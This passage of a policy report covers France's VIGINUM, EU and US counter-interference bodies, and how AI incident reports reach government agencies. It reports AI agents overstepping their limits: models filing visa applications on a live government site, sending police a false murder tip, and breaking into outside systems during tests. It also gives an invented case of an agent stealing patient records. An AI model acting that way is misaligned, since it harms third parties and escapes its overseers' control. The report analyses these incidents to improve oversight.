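2. Someone spreads it, or means to, deliberately, on a large scale and by artificial or automated means.
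3. A foreign state or another foreign entity is directly or indirectly involved.
4. The operation could harm France's fundamental interests.

The third condition is easier to meet than its equivalent in Britain's foreign interference offence, because VIGINUM can act on a foreign company's campaign even if nobody knows who hired the company. The difference is reasonable because a conviction for the British offence can lead to prison, while VIGINUM can only publish its findings and pass them on.

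A case usually begins when analysts notice accounts or websites behaving oddly, or recognise a network they already follow. They trace the material back towards whoever posted it first. According to the Sénat, VIGINUM sent other parts of government 164 documents in the year to August 2025: 128 short detection reports, 32 threat analyses and only four full studies of an operation.

Marc-Antoine Brillant, the head of VIGINUM, told a closed parliamentary hearing in April 2026 that the agency's work stops once it has described an operation (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 68*, 2026). VIGINUM collects clues, and the intelligence services look for proof of who was responsible. A committee under the secretariat coordinates the response. The foreign ministry may accuse a state, prosecutors may open a case, and Arcom, the French media regulator, can use VIGINUM's findings when it investigates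 a platform under EU law.

On 6 May 2025, VIGINUM published a study of Storm-1516, a Russian operation that produces fake news reports and websites. The French government accused Russian actors of involvement the same day, in the Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries implicated in the Storm-1516* (2025).

The agency uses only open sources and cannot intercept communications as the intelligence services can. In 2024 it could collect data only from platforms with more than five million visitors a month in France, and had to delete the data within four months. It could not collect private messages, enter closed groups or use facial recognition. A committee of eight receives all the agency's analyses and publishes an annual report. In 2024 its members included a judge, an ambassador and two journalists.

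The government loosened some of these rules in early 2026. It removed the five-million threshold because some campaigns start on very small platforms. It also let VIGINUM keep data somewhat longer. In exchange, the committee gained more power to supervise the agency's daily work.

### Fake websites before the 2026 French local elections

Between 9 and 19 February 2026, someone registered four websites attacking La France Insoumise, a left-wing party, and its candidates in the local elections on 15 and 22 March. One was the supposed blog of a former assistant who accused the party's candidate for mayor of Marseille of rape. Another claimed to guide Muslim voters to sympathetic candidates. VIGINUM later tied two more sites to the operation, which it named Rokh Solis. One posed as a radical Islamist group that praised the guide for Muslim voters, and the other as a Catholic nationalist association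 that warned against it. The operators invented both sides of the argument, probably to draw real people into it.

Some of the images on the sites came from Google's Gemini model, and VIGINUM thought AI had probably produced other material on a linked Facebook page. About 500 Facebook pages, many of them beauty pages with no followers, liked that page's first post on the day it appeared. On 6 March, 21 fake accounts posted the same link under a candidate's video within about a minute of one another. As part of the campaign, someone also put up posters in Marseille with a code that led to the false blog.

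The operators carelessly uploaded a screenshot of what was probably their own desktop and misspelled the Marseille candidate's name in several account addresses. VIGINUM found Hebrew characters in one site's data and a TikTok account located in Israel. Other clues pointed to BlackCore, the Israeli company that VIGINUM also linked to activity before the Scottish elections. VIGINUM could not establish who had paid for the campaign or exactly what each participant had done.

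The operators used AI instead of paying an illustrator, but the published evidence doesn't show that AI ran the fake accounts. Much of the promotion relied on fake likes, an older tactic, and few people saw the material. VIGINUM found four foreign operations around these elections. Its deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, said in *Ingérences numériques étrangères* (Pédech, 2026) that none seemed likely to have distorted what voters knew.

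VIGINUM published its full study on 11 June, almost three months after the vote. It had described the operation in a public bulletin during the campaign without naming a country or company. At the April hearing, Arnaud Le Gall, an MP for the targeted party, asked why the government had quickly blamed Russia for a smear against another candidate but had blamed nobody for this one. He suspected it was easier to accuse a hostile country than a friendly one.

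Nicolas Roche, who heads the secretariat, answered that VIGINUM already knew Storm-1516's methods but had to investigate the new network from scratch. Brillant said his staff can connect an operation to a known network in six hours but may need two and a half months for a new one. VIGINUM eventually pointed to an Israeli company, which supports their explanation. But a body that answers to the prime minister will always face this question, and voters had to decide in March.

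### Reports published and harm prevented

VIGINUM detected 259 suspicious phenomena in 2024 and tied 174 of them to foreign interference. At the hearing, Brillant put the number of foreign operations that year at around 300. The two counts may only differ in what they included, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about comparing years. A count can also rise because attackers are busier or because the agency has become better at finding them.

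The Russians clearly did not stop Storm-1516 when France publicly named them. VIGINUM's study covered 77 of its operations up to March 2025. Brillant put the total at more than 160 in April 2026, and a month later Dhiver spoke of more than 200 actions against French interests in two years, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 69* (2026), though these counts may not be strictly comparable. *Contre les ingérences, pour un nouveau bouclier démocratique, français et européen !* (2026), from the government's planning body, the Haut-Commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan, called VIGINUM essential but purely reactive.

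The clearest practical success was the suspension of false local news sites. A network linked to Storm-1516 had created nearly 120 of them in France since the previous summer and filled them with harmless AI-written local stories, among which it could place political attacks. VIGINUM reported the sites with French domain names to Afnic, the association that manages those names. Afnic asked the registered owners to confirm their identities, and 99% did not reply. Afnic suspended the sites in about six days, although the attackers can still register names elsewhere. According to EDMO's *Storm-1516*, German journalists found that the same operation had created more than 100 fictitious sites in German.

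Neither VIGINUM nor the government can order a platform to delete an account. VIGINUM reports accounts that break the platform's own rules, and the platform decides whether to delete them. Roche thought platforms cooperated better than usual during the elections partly because they knew the government would publish a bulletin every Friday.

It is much harder to show that any of this changed what people believed or how they voted. Brillant counts an operation as having an impact only if it changes behaviour, and said no serious study had found a reliable way to measure this. View counts are a poor substitute, because an operation may have an effect even when few people see it. Fake accounts linked to Azerbaijan got only a few dozen views for posts about New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, but he believed the posts had probably hardened the positions of some independence leaders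 there. VIGINUM has built a scoring tool that estimates risk from how an operation spreads between platforms and communities. Staff use the score to help decide what to look at first, but it doesn't measure harm.

Sylvie Josserand, a member of the far-right National Rally, questioned the whole effort by citing VIGINUM's own finding that false information made up only 0.16% of the time French people spent on media. The figure is a fair warning against assuming that every false story changes an election. But a national average could hide a campaign aimed at a few thousand voters in one city. The figure also covers only false information, and Brillant estimated that 80% of the material VIGINUM deals with is true information that someone has twisted to serve a purpose.

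### The European Union and the Helsinki centre

The EU mostly pools analysis. Its Hybrid Fusion Cell, created in 2016, is part of the EU unit that combines civilian and military intelligence. National intelligence services choose what to send it. The cell compares their reports with open sources and the EU's own diplomatic reporting, and writes assessments for EU institutions and member governments. The European Commission, the EU's diplomatic service or the member states then decide what to do.

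In *Assessing Information Ecosystems*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Wanless (2026) point out that this system split Romania's annulled election into separate problems for different institutions. The EU brought several of the responses together under pressure, but it had no routine for choosing who should lead or what to do first.

The Commission announced the European Centre for Democratic Resilience in November 2025 as part of its European Democracy Shield, a programme to protect elections and public debate. Brillant told the April hearing that France had insisted that the centre, unlike VIGINUM, should have no operational role and should not monitor debate in member states, which France regards as a matter of national security. He said the centre's main purpose is to help national bodies work in compatible ways. France hopes that other countries will adopt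 its definition, which concentrates on deceptive behaviour rather than opinions. Brillant knew of no equivalent to VIGINUM outside Sweden, so for now the centre has few similar bodies to connect.

Hybrid CoE in Helsinki has even less to do with live incidents. It opened in 2017 and works with the EU and NATO but is independent of them. It had about 40 staff and a budget of €4.23 million in 2023. The centre trains officials, runs exercises and studies weaknesses such as an exposed power grid or a badly written law. It has no operational powers, so a government under attack can use what it learned there but can't ask the centre to stop the attack. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States, one of its founders, would leave the centre.

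### What the United States closed

By 2024, the United States had several joint bodies for foreign influence and cyber threats. It has since closed, or announced plans to close, the five below.

| Body | Work | What happened | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department's Global Engagement Center | Coordinated efforts against foreign propaganda | Closed in December 2024 | Congress did not renew its authority |
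| Its successor, R/FIMI | Continued part of that work | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it in April 2025 | Free speech |
| FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated covert foreign influence | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February 2025 | Other priorities, and the risk of political misuse |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Combined intelligence on foreign influence | Gabbard announced its closure in August 2025 | Duplicated other offices |
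| Cyber threat centre | Combined intelligence on cyber threats | Gabbard announced plans to dissolve it in August 2025 | Part of a plan to shrink her office |

Rubio said that the State Department's operation had "nearly destroyed America's long free speech history". The Atlantic Council's *In the fight against foreign information manipulation, the US can’t afford to*, which criticised the closures, conceded that such concerns had some merit. The Global Engagement Center was supposed to deal with foreign propaganda, but it had given grants to organisations including the Global Disinformation Index, which also rated American publishers and labelled some right-wing outlets as sources of disinformation.

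This was a good reason to stop such grants, but a weaker one for closing an office that could have kept studying Russian operations without them. It applies even less to the cyber threat centre. The claim of duplication is more plausible. Gabbard's office said that the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center already covered the Foreign Malign Influence Center's work. The country lost little if those two bodies took over its analysts and tasks, but a good deal if they took over only responsibility for the subject.

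The influence centre also ran a process for warning the public about foreign interference. Intelligence officials judged how credible a report of interference was and could pass it to senior officials from several departments, who decided whether to recommend a warning. Such decisions are difficult, as the Obama administration found in 2016, and it helps to agree beforehand who will make them. It is less clear who would make them now.

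*America Exposed* (2025), a report by the American political reform group Issue One, listed other losses. The offices had shared warnings with one another, improved attribution, and built relationships with states, cities and companies. Those relationships are hard to rebuild because the people involved find other jobs. The report also argued that the consequences were already visible in attacks on pipelines and hospitals. But two of its three main case studies date from 2021, long before the closures, and the influence offices would not have stopped hackers anyway. As with VIGINUM, nobody has a good measure of what these bodies prevented, so their defenders can't easily prove what has been lost.

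The United States still has some of the capabilities to counter hybrid threats, but it has lost most of the bodies where its agencies compared what they knew. The FBI can investigate foreign agents who break the law, intelligence agencies still collect information on foreign campaigns, and Cyber Command can disrupt them abroad. CISA still protects networks, though with a much smaller staff, and it paused its work on election disinformation in February 2025.

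Congress wrote the Foreign Malign Influence Center into law in 2019, but Gabbard announced its closure less than three years after it opened. British MPs want a statutory basis for their own centre, which would give it clearer powers, but the American experience suggests it would also need support from more than one party to last.

VIGINUM has more of that support so far. Josserand criticised European plans but called VIGINUM an essential tool whose effectiveness depends on its independence. The agency's focus on fake accounts and automated posting probably helps, because it rarely has to decide which political claims are true. But the support is fragile. In November 2025 a senator asked who was examining how a National Rally candidate had become popular on TikTok so quickly, and another senator called the remark scandalous. An agency that accepted such a request would soon face the same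 opposition as the American offices.

### Does "hybrid" describe one problem?

Csernatoni and Wanless question the category that many of these bodies exist to deal with. They accept "hybrid" as convenient shorthand but think it makes for poor analysis, because it covers everything from cut undersea cables to false news. They separate three problems that the label tends to mix:

- Somebody attacks on purpose, which calls for police work, counterintelligence or sanctions.
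- A company weakens the system through carelessness or greed, which calls for regulation and liability.
- Many people and systems interact in ways that nobody controls, which calls for monitoring and gradual repair.

A government may mistake ordinary business for a security threat, or a hostile act for a market failure. Csernatoni and Wanless also argue that the label "hybrid threats" hides weaknesses at home. If officials picture a healthy society under attack from outside, they may overlook the decline of local newspapers, platforms that profit from outrage, and voters who distrust their institutions for good reasons.

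Defenders of the concept answer the second criticism by pointing out that Hybrid CoE defines hybrid threats partly by how attackers exploit weaknesses in democratic societies, so anyone who uses the term as the centre intends has to study those weaknesses. The term is also useful in practice because it gives a port official, an election organiser and a cyber analyst a reason to compare small oddities that each might otherwise ignore.

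Permanent joint bodies work less well for cases like Belfast, where the best-known people spreading false claims did so openly. Calling that a hybrid threat would not have helped officials decide what to do, and might have led them to look for Russian involvement.

Csernatoni and Wanless prefer regular assessments of each country's whole information system and temporary teams for particular problems, such as an election or damage to a cable. The teams would have fixed end dates and review their work afterwards. They want to avoid a "permanent supersilo above existing silos", and also observe that many European hybrid offices lack authority because other departments compete with them.

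The French experience is a reason to keep a permanent team. VIGINUM's staff could recognise Storm-1516 within hours because they had followed it for years, which a team formed in January for a March election could not have done. In 2026 France paired VIGINUM, which did the detection, with a temporary network that also included the interior ministry, the media regulator, the campaign finance authority and others. The network met every week during the campaign and decided what to tell candidates and the public. Its chair, Roche, a government-appointed civil servant, told parliament that France still had to decide how independent the network should be for the 2027 presidential election.

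### New boundaries

A joint body removes some boundaries between agencies, but its own remit creates new ones. VIGINUM deals with hidden foreign operations, so its remit excludes supporters of Donald Trump who campaign openly for European far-right parties. Roche pointed out that someone with 60 million followers doesn't need fake accounts. A member of parliament asked why France had no similar body for open influence, since both kinds can change how people vote. The reason is probably that a government agency that monitored open political speech would be far more dangerous than one that looks for fake accounts.

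The foreign ministry does some of this work. In September 2025 it launched French Response, a social media account that rebuts false claims about France, often with sarcasm. By the following May, the account had more than 200,000 followers on X. The armed forces also run their own influence operations abroad. French senators warned that French Response made coordination with VIGINUM more pressing. Someone now has to decide whether VIGINUM should quietly investigate a false video as a covert operation or the ministry should answer it at once as an insult. A quick answer could give the video a larger audience.

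Falsehoods spread from abroad for money are another difficult case. In December 2025 a young man in Burkina Faso posted an AI-generated video of a coup in France, and it drew more than 17 million views. He wanted to advertise his skill at making such videos. According to Assemblée nationale records, VIGINUM treats profitable falsehoods from abroad as interference if they meet its conditions, which seems sensible because the audience sees the same thing whatever the motive. But the foreign ministry has no government to blame, and the platform's payments to popular creators may be a better target than the creators.

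The largest gap is harm that AI systems cause without anyone intending it. A chatbot that wrongly calls a genuine police video fake has no foreign operator, so bodies built for hybrid threats have no obvious reason to take the case. The NCSC could have dealt with an intrusion like the one at Medicare, because its work starts with the damaged computer, but it would still have needed someone who understood why the model behaved as it did. France partly connects work on hybrid threats with AI evaluation. Roche also co-chairs Inesia, the national institute for evaluating AI, and VIGINUM's AI laboratory works with it. Their joint research includes attempts to measure whether platforms' algorithms favour some political content, which may happen without an attacker.

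## Getting an incident report to every agency that needs it

A joint body can act on an AI incident only if someone tells it what happened. When an AI agent does something nobody asked for, its developer is often the first to find out. The developer has to work out whether any law requires a report and who should receive it. Other agencies may hear about the incident only if the first recipient passes the report on.

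### Twenty visa applications and a false murder tip

In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, in addition to the 20 visa applications filed on a live State Department website in May and August. Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September. The dates below come from *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) and from Hoefer.

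| Recipient | What had happened | When Anthropic told them |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | One visa application in May and 19 in August | 8 October |
| Philadelphia police | A false tip in July | Early October |
| Super Intelligence Force, the White House's coordinating body for AI | These and other cases | By 9 October |
| The public | The same cases, in less detail | 9 October |

The State Department therefore learned of the first application more than four months after the model sent it, and of the rest at least 38 days after. Philadelphia police criticised a delay of about two months. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the incidents. A false form submitted through a public web page looks much like any other, and neither recipient is known to have realised on its own that an AI model had written to it.

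Anthropic had already struggled to find such cases. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three break-ins by its models, but the search missed some tests that had internet access. In August it identified those tests and found among them a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. As in the Medicare case, a legal deadline that starts on discovery would not have shortened the seven months it took to find the fourth break-in.

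Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the company briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names protects the agencies whose sites the models used, but gives other agencies less help in checking whether they have the same problem.

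The Force told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public, and to help repair any damage. It left Anthropic to contact the organisations. The Force's statement did not mention CISA, which could have warned other agencies that have public forms.

### What triggers a duty to report

Most reporting laws depend on what was harmed, who was responsible for it, and how badly. The table covers four kinds of trigger.

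| Trigger | Law | Who must report | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data breach | EU data protection law (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for the personal data | Data protection authority | 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| Network intrusion or failure | EU network security directive (NIS2) | Mostly larger organisations in listed sectors, such as health and energy | National cyber response team or regulator | Warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 |
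| Network intrusion or failure | US critical infrastructure law (CIRCIA), once its rule is final | Operators of essential services | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 after paying a ransom |
| Illegal content | EU Digital Services Act | Hosting services that suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety | Police or judicial authorities | Promptly |
| Dangerous AI behaviour | EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | EU AI Office | Without undue delay |
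| Dangerous AI behaviour | California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

Anthropic's two cases probably triggered none of these duties. No personal data is known to have leaked, and the State Department said its systems were never compromised. The police received the false tip privately, so there was no illegal post for a platform to report. Nobody died or was hurt. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agent has escaped its limits.

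One event can trigger several reporting duties, as this invented case shows. An AI agent doing research for a customer enters a hospital's network in an EU country. It copies 5,000 patient records and crashes the appointment system for two days. The agent then posts some of the records on a forum, with a threat against a doctor.

The hospital discovers the intrusion at 09:00 on Monday. It must warn the national cyber team by 09:00 on Tuesday. By Thursday morning, it must send the team a fuller notice and report to the data protection authority. It will probably also have to tell its patients. The forum must alert the police once it learns of the threat. The agent's developer may have to report to the AI Office, but only after it learns what its agent did, which could take weeks.

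The hospital knows what the AI agent damaged, but the developer has the records that might explain why. Without those records, the cyber team could spend weeks looking for a human hacker. If the developer discovers the incident first, the hospital's reporting deadlines don't start until someone tells the hospital, and NIS2 does not require an outside developer to do that.

NIST, the American standards institute, has been trying to separate these kinds of event. The May presentation *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) divides incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. The second group includes both a criminal who uses a model to help make a bioweapon and a model that encourages a user's delusions. Reports of those two cases would need to go to very different recipients, so a reporting form has to record what happened as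 well as whether AI caused it.

### The American response

On 9 October, the Force demanded that all AI companies disclose incidents involving their models immediately, repair the harm, and cooperate with federal and state police. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the Force's leaders said. But Curi and colleagues noted that the statement named no penalty for companies that don't disclose incidents.

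The demand partly rests on an accord that AI companies signed with the White House in late September, which Trump has called "morally binding", according to Stan. The signatories promised controls and audits. Such an accord can pressure a company that values its relations with the government, but a court might not enforce it.

The reporting system that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, is to build for the Force should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules). By early December the government had announced no finished process for these reports, so companies were under orders to report immediately but had no settled place to send their reports. The president's science advisers will write the Force's report on AI risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists "model control and accountability"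 among that report's three subjects.

Michael can reach the military quickly, which would help if an agent attacked a defence network. He has less obvious reason to think of alerting a city police department. Getting a report to every agency that needs it depends largely on whether his office has to pass reports on, and how soon.

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The last three, which deal with reporting, are to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government, and share information publicly. The agencies also want companies to set up a channel for outsiders to report what an agent has done to them. Philadelphia police could have reported through such a channel if they had suspected an AI model.

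The practices cover more than hacking. A control incident could involve an unauthorised payment, a message to a stranger, or the movement of a machine. Hoefer thought the visa applications looked like a control incident. The practices also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies can share incidents and near-misses with all three agencies.

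gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, explains that the practices are particularly relevant to models that companies have not released or that run with weaker safeguards. That fits the cases of 2026, most of which happened during testing. But Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argued that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is fair in that the developer gets most of the instructions, while a victim has to rely on ordinary cyber guidance that may assume a human attacker.

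Victims' reporting duties are not settled either. Congress passed CIRCIA, the law on reporting attacks on critical infrastructure, in 2022. In July 2026, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (SC Media, 2026) reported that CISA expected to finish its rule implementing the law within about two months. In November the rule was still waiting for White House review, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

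### State laws and their thresholds

California's SB 53 sets the clearest duty in American law for AI developers to report incidents, but it covers few of them. Developers must report deaths or injuries that occur after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape oversight also counts, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

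From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. Fischer and Presta write that both states use essentially the same definition as California and that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. A shorter deadline makes no difference to an incident that falls below the threshold. If these laws covered any significant unauthorised use of an outside system, they would include the visa forms, but also many trivial cases.

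The Office of Emergency Services may pass California's reports to other state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not require it to. A developer could meet its duty in full without CISA receiving the report. When people are in imminent danger, the developer must report directly to an appropriate police or public safety authority, which makes sense because those bodies can send someone.

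### Four European duties and one proposed form

The EU has more reporting laws than the United States, but each was written for a different kind of harm. NIS2 covers significant incidents, such as those that severely disrupt a service or could do so. It applies to organisations in listed sectors, including hospitals, cloud providers and public bodies. A company is not covered merely because it develops AI models. When an incident affects several member states, the national authority that receives the report should inform the other affected states and ENISA, the EU's cyber agency.

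Under the GDPR, the organisation responsible for personal data must report a breach to a data protection authority. Any company it has hired to handle the data must tell it about the breach without undue delay. The organisation must also tell the people whose data leaked when the risk to them is high. The authority can therefore learn of an AI agent that copied patient records, but it is not entitled to a report on one that took only a machine's software passwords.

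The Digital Services Act imposes no general duty to report incidents. Most reports under it go from users and specialist organisations to platforms. A platform has to contact the authorities only when it suspects a serious threat to someone's safety, which would not include a chatbot's false answer about a politician.

The AI Act comes closest to covering an AI system that misbehaves. It defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further. Developers who follow it send a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days if their model has contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

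OpenAI reported its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach at all, because it caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The investigation may clarify what a report should contain, and perhaps whether OpenAI had a duty to report.

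In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, which ENISA would run. An organisation would submit one report, and the system would send the relevant parts to each authority. The proposal covers NIS2, the GDPR, and EU laws on financial firms, digital identity services and the physical protection of critical organisations. The Commission also proposed limiting GDPR reports to breaches that pose a high risk to people and extending the deadline for those reports to 96 hours.

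The European Parliament and the member states have to agree before any of this becomes law, and the Commission's text then allows 18 months before organisations must use the entry point. Under that timetable, the duty could not start before May 2027, 18 months after the Commission's proposal. For now, organisations have to report separately.

The proposal also leaves out reports to the AI Office. The hospital in the invented case could use one form for its two reports, but the agent's developer would still report to the AI Office separately. The entry point would reduce the hospital's work without combining its information with the developer's.

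### Britain's planned amendments

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as the government introduced it, would require essential services and their technology suppliers to report incidents faster. An organisation would send a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72. Both would go to its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) at the same time, so the NCSC would no longer depend on the regulator to pass them on.

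The planned amendments would add serious AI incidents and near misses to the reporting duty, and make sure someone can properly review serious incidents afterwards. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that success would depend on which organisations the duty covers and how the law defines "frontier" and "incidents". She also argued that companies need to monitor their agents as they run, because a duty to report is of little use if nobody notices the incident for months.

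The bill mostly covers the services that people depend on. Parliament could extend it to AI developers, or require only the hospital or power company to report what an AI agent did to it. Leaving developers out would have missed most of 2026's cases, because the developer usually knew first. If developers had to report, Parliament would also need to decide who receives their reports, since an AI company has no regulator equivalent to a hospital's. The AI Security Institute could assess the model but has no power to make the company change it.

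### Three ways to route a report

A government can have one agency receive and forward every report, use one form that goes to several agencies at once, or let each agency collect its own reports.

| Design | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recipient that forwards | California's emergency office | The company knows whom to call | Everyone else depends on the recipient |
| One form sent to many | The EU's proposed entry point | Agencies hear at the same time | The form may not suit all of them |
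| Separate duties | The EU's current laws | Each agency gets what it needs | The company may overlook one or send conflicting accounts |

The most developed proposal for a single recipient comes from Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*. He modelled it on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. It has three phases:

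1. Before releasing an advanced model, the developer writes a "national security case", an argument with evidence that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in the case counts as an incident.
2. The developer notifies one government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency coordinates an emergency response if necessary.
3. The agency investigates, with access to the model and the company's documents. It can then make every relevant developer improve its safety and security.

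The first phase's definition of an incident improves on a list of harms because it can require a report even when nobody was hurt. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot break into a well-protected network, and the model does so in a customer's test. The result weakens the claim, so the developer has to report it. The rule would catch many near-misses this way. But the developer writes the claims, so it could avoid reports by claiming little. The government would have to check that the claims cover enough before the model is released.

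Ortega limited the regime to models that the public can already use, although he said developers could in principle write such cases for models they use internally. That limit would have excluded many of the incidents of 2026, which happened in training and testing. The regime also covers only the most extreme threats, so a false tip to the police would probably fall outside it. The third phase may be its strongest feature, because a fault in one company's model could also exist in another's, and the agency could make both companies act.

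If a report goes to only one recipient, one missed message leaves everyone uninformed, as nearly happened when OpenAI's email sat unread at Services Australia. Suppose five agencies need a report and each reads a message sent to it 90% of the time, independently of the others. Suppose also that a central recipient always forwards a report it reads, and that the software behind a shared form works 99% of the time.

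| Design | All five agencies read the report | None does |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reports to all five | 59% | 0.001% |
| One of the five forwards to the other four | 59% | 10% |
| One form with automatic copies to all five | 58% | 1% |

The three designs differ greatly in the chance that nobody is informed, though the chance that everybody is informed is almost the same. The figures overstate how well separate duties work, because they assume that the company sends all five reports, and they leave out incidents that the company has not noticed. The single-recipient design would be much safer if the company had to telephone a duty officer whenever it got no acknowledgement within an hour. If the call also succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that nobody in government knows falls from 10% to 1%.

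Once CIRCIA's rule takes effect, CISA will also have to share the reports it receives with the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours. A similar deadline for Michael's office would make reports much less likely to stop there.

### Secrecy, lawsuits and too many reports

Putting reports in one place also makes that place a target. A good report may explain how an agent got into a system that its owner has not yet repaired. In January 2024 hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses, although CISA found no evidence that they had taken any data. A shared form could reduce the risk by sending the technical details of a break-in only to the agencies that need them, and not, for example, to the police, who can start a case without them.

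If intelligence officials classify a report to the government, they may be unable to forward it to a city or a hospital. The developer should therefore always tell the victim directly. When several companies are involved, it can be unclear which one should do this. Fischer and Presta describe how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, after a newspaper asked. A reporting law would have to assign the duty to report to either the lab or the model's developer, or each may wait for the other.

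Companies also have legal reasons to say little. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face break-in, according to *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* (Dempsey). Alabama demanded documents later that month, and California did in September. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued the company on 16 November over 80 loss-of-control incidents. Investigators want a candid account of when engineers first saw a fault, and Hoefer warns that reports become more sensitive as they become more useful.

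The White House has tried to reassure companies. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the Force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents. *Google cuts patch secrecy as AI outpaces old fix deadlines* (Linford, 2026) described a year of relief for voluntary reports made in good faith, where relief is lawful and in the public interest. But a recommendation to federal agencies does not stop a state attorney general from suing. It is also unclear whether a report counts as voluntary when the Force has called it "not optional".

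CIRCIA offers a better balance. It generally stops regulators from using a company's report to punish the company, and keeps the report itself out of court. Investigators can still build a case from other evidence, so a careless company can be held responsible even if it reports the incident. Similar protection for AI incident reports would require an act of Congress, which would also need to bind the states to give companies much confidence.

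Agencies could also receive too many reports to examine each one closely. Dempsey cites one account of tens of thousands of incidents at the leading AI companies. If an agency received 30,000 reports a year, about three people could spend ten minutes reading each one, but spending a full day on each would take more than 130 people. A small staff could therefore sort the reports, but only if the form helps them see quickly which ones are serious. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to score the severity of their incidents, but list a common scale as future work. Until the agencies agree on a scale, one company could rate an incident "moderate" that another would rate "severe".

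CISA has been working on the same problem with ordinary cyberattacks. In November it revised its incident form to remove duplicate questions and help analysts decide which reports to read first (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). Companies, however, complain of having to file too many reports. A utility may have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition (Ampyx Cyber, *CIRCIA Harmonization*).

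Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that governments should connect each reporting duty to a public purpose before trying to harmonise the duties. For AI incidents, this would mean asking for different information at different times. A victim needs a warning within hours, even if the developer knows only which system its agent entered. An agency that has to warn others needs to know the agent's method soon afterwards. Researchers studying why the model did it can wait a few weeks for a more complete explanation. Requiring all of this at once on a single form would either delay the warning or lead developers to guess at the explanation.

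## Deciding who acts before the crisis

An incident report helps only if the people who receive it know what they have to decide. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, warns that "reporting is not response" and that no US federal plan covers an AI system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

A government can settle many of these decisions in advance. Officials choose several scenarios and list the decisions each would require. For each decision, they name who takes it, under what law, and who stands in if that person is away. They also set escalation thresholds so nobody has to argue about when to call ministers. Then they rehearse and fix what went wrong.

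### Exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

RAND Europe, working with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, simulated an AI crisis with three governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members over two turns.

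In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting its own failure and damaging a national asset. Officials could not independently test the model and had to rely on what the developer told them.

In the second turn, a rival's open-weight model appeared. It was just as capable and had few safety measures, and anyone could download and run it. Pressuring the first developer was no longer enough, because criminals could switch to a model that nobody could withdraw.

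Officials had no agreed triggers for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also could not decide what to protect first, because they lacked a basic assessment of how exposed essential services were to AI-enabled attacks. They asked for escalation thresholds to be agreed in advance, as the Turing Institute's researchers did after their own simulation.

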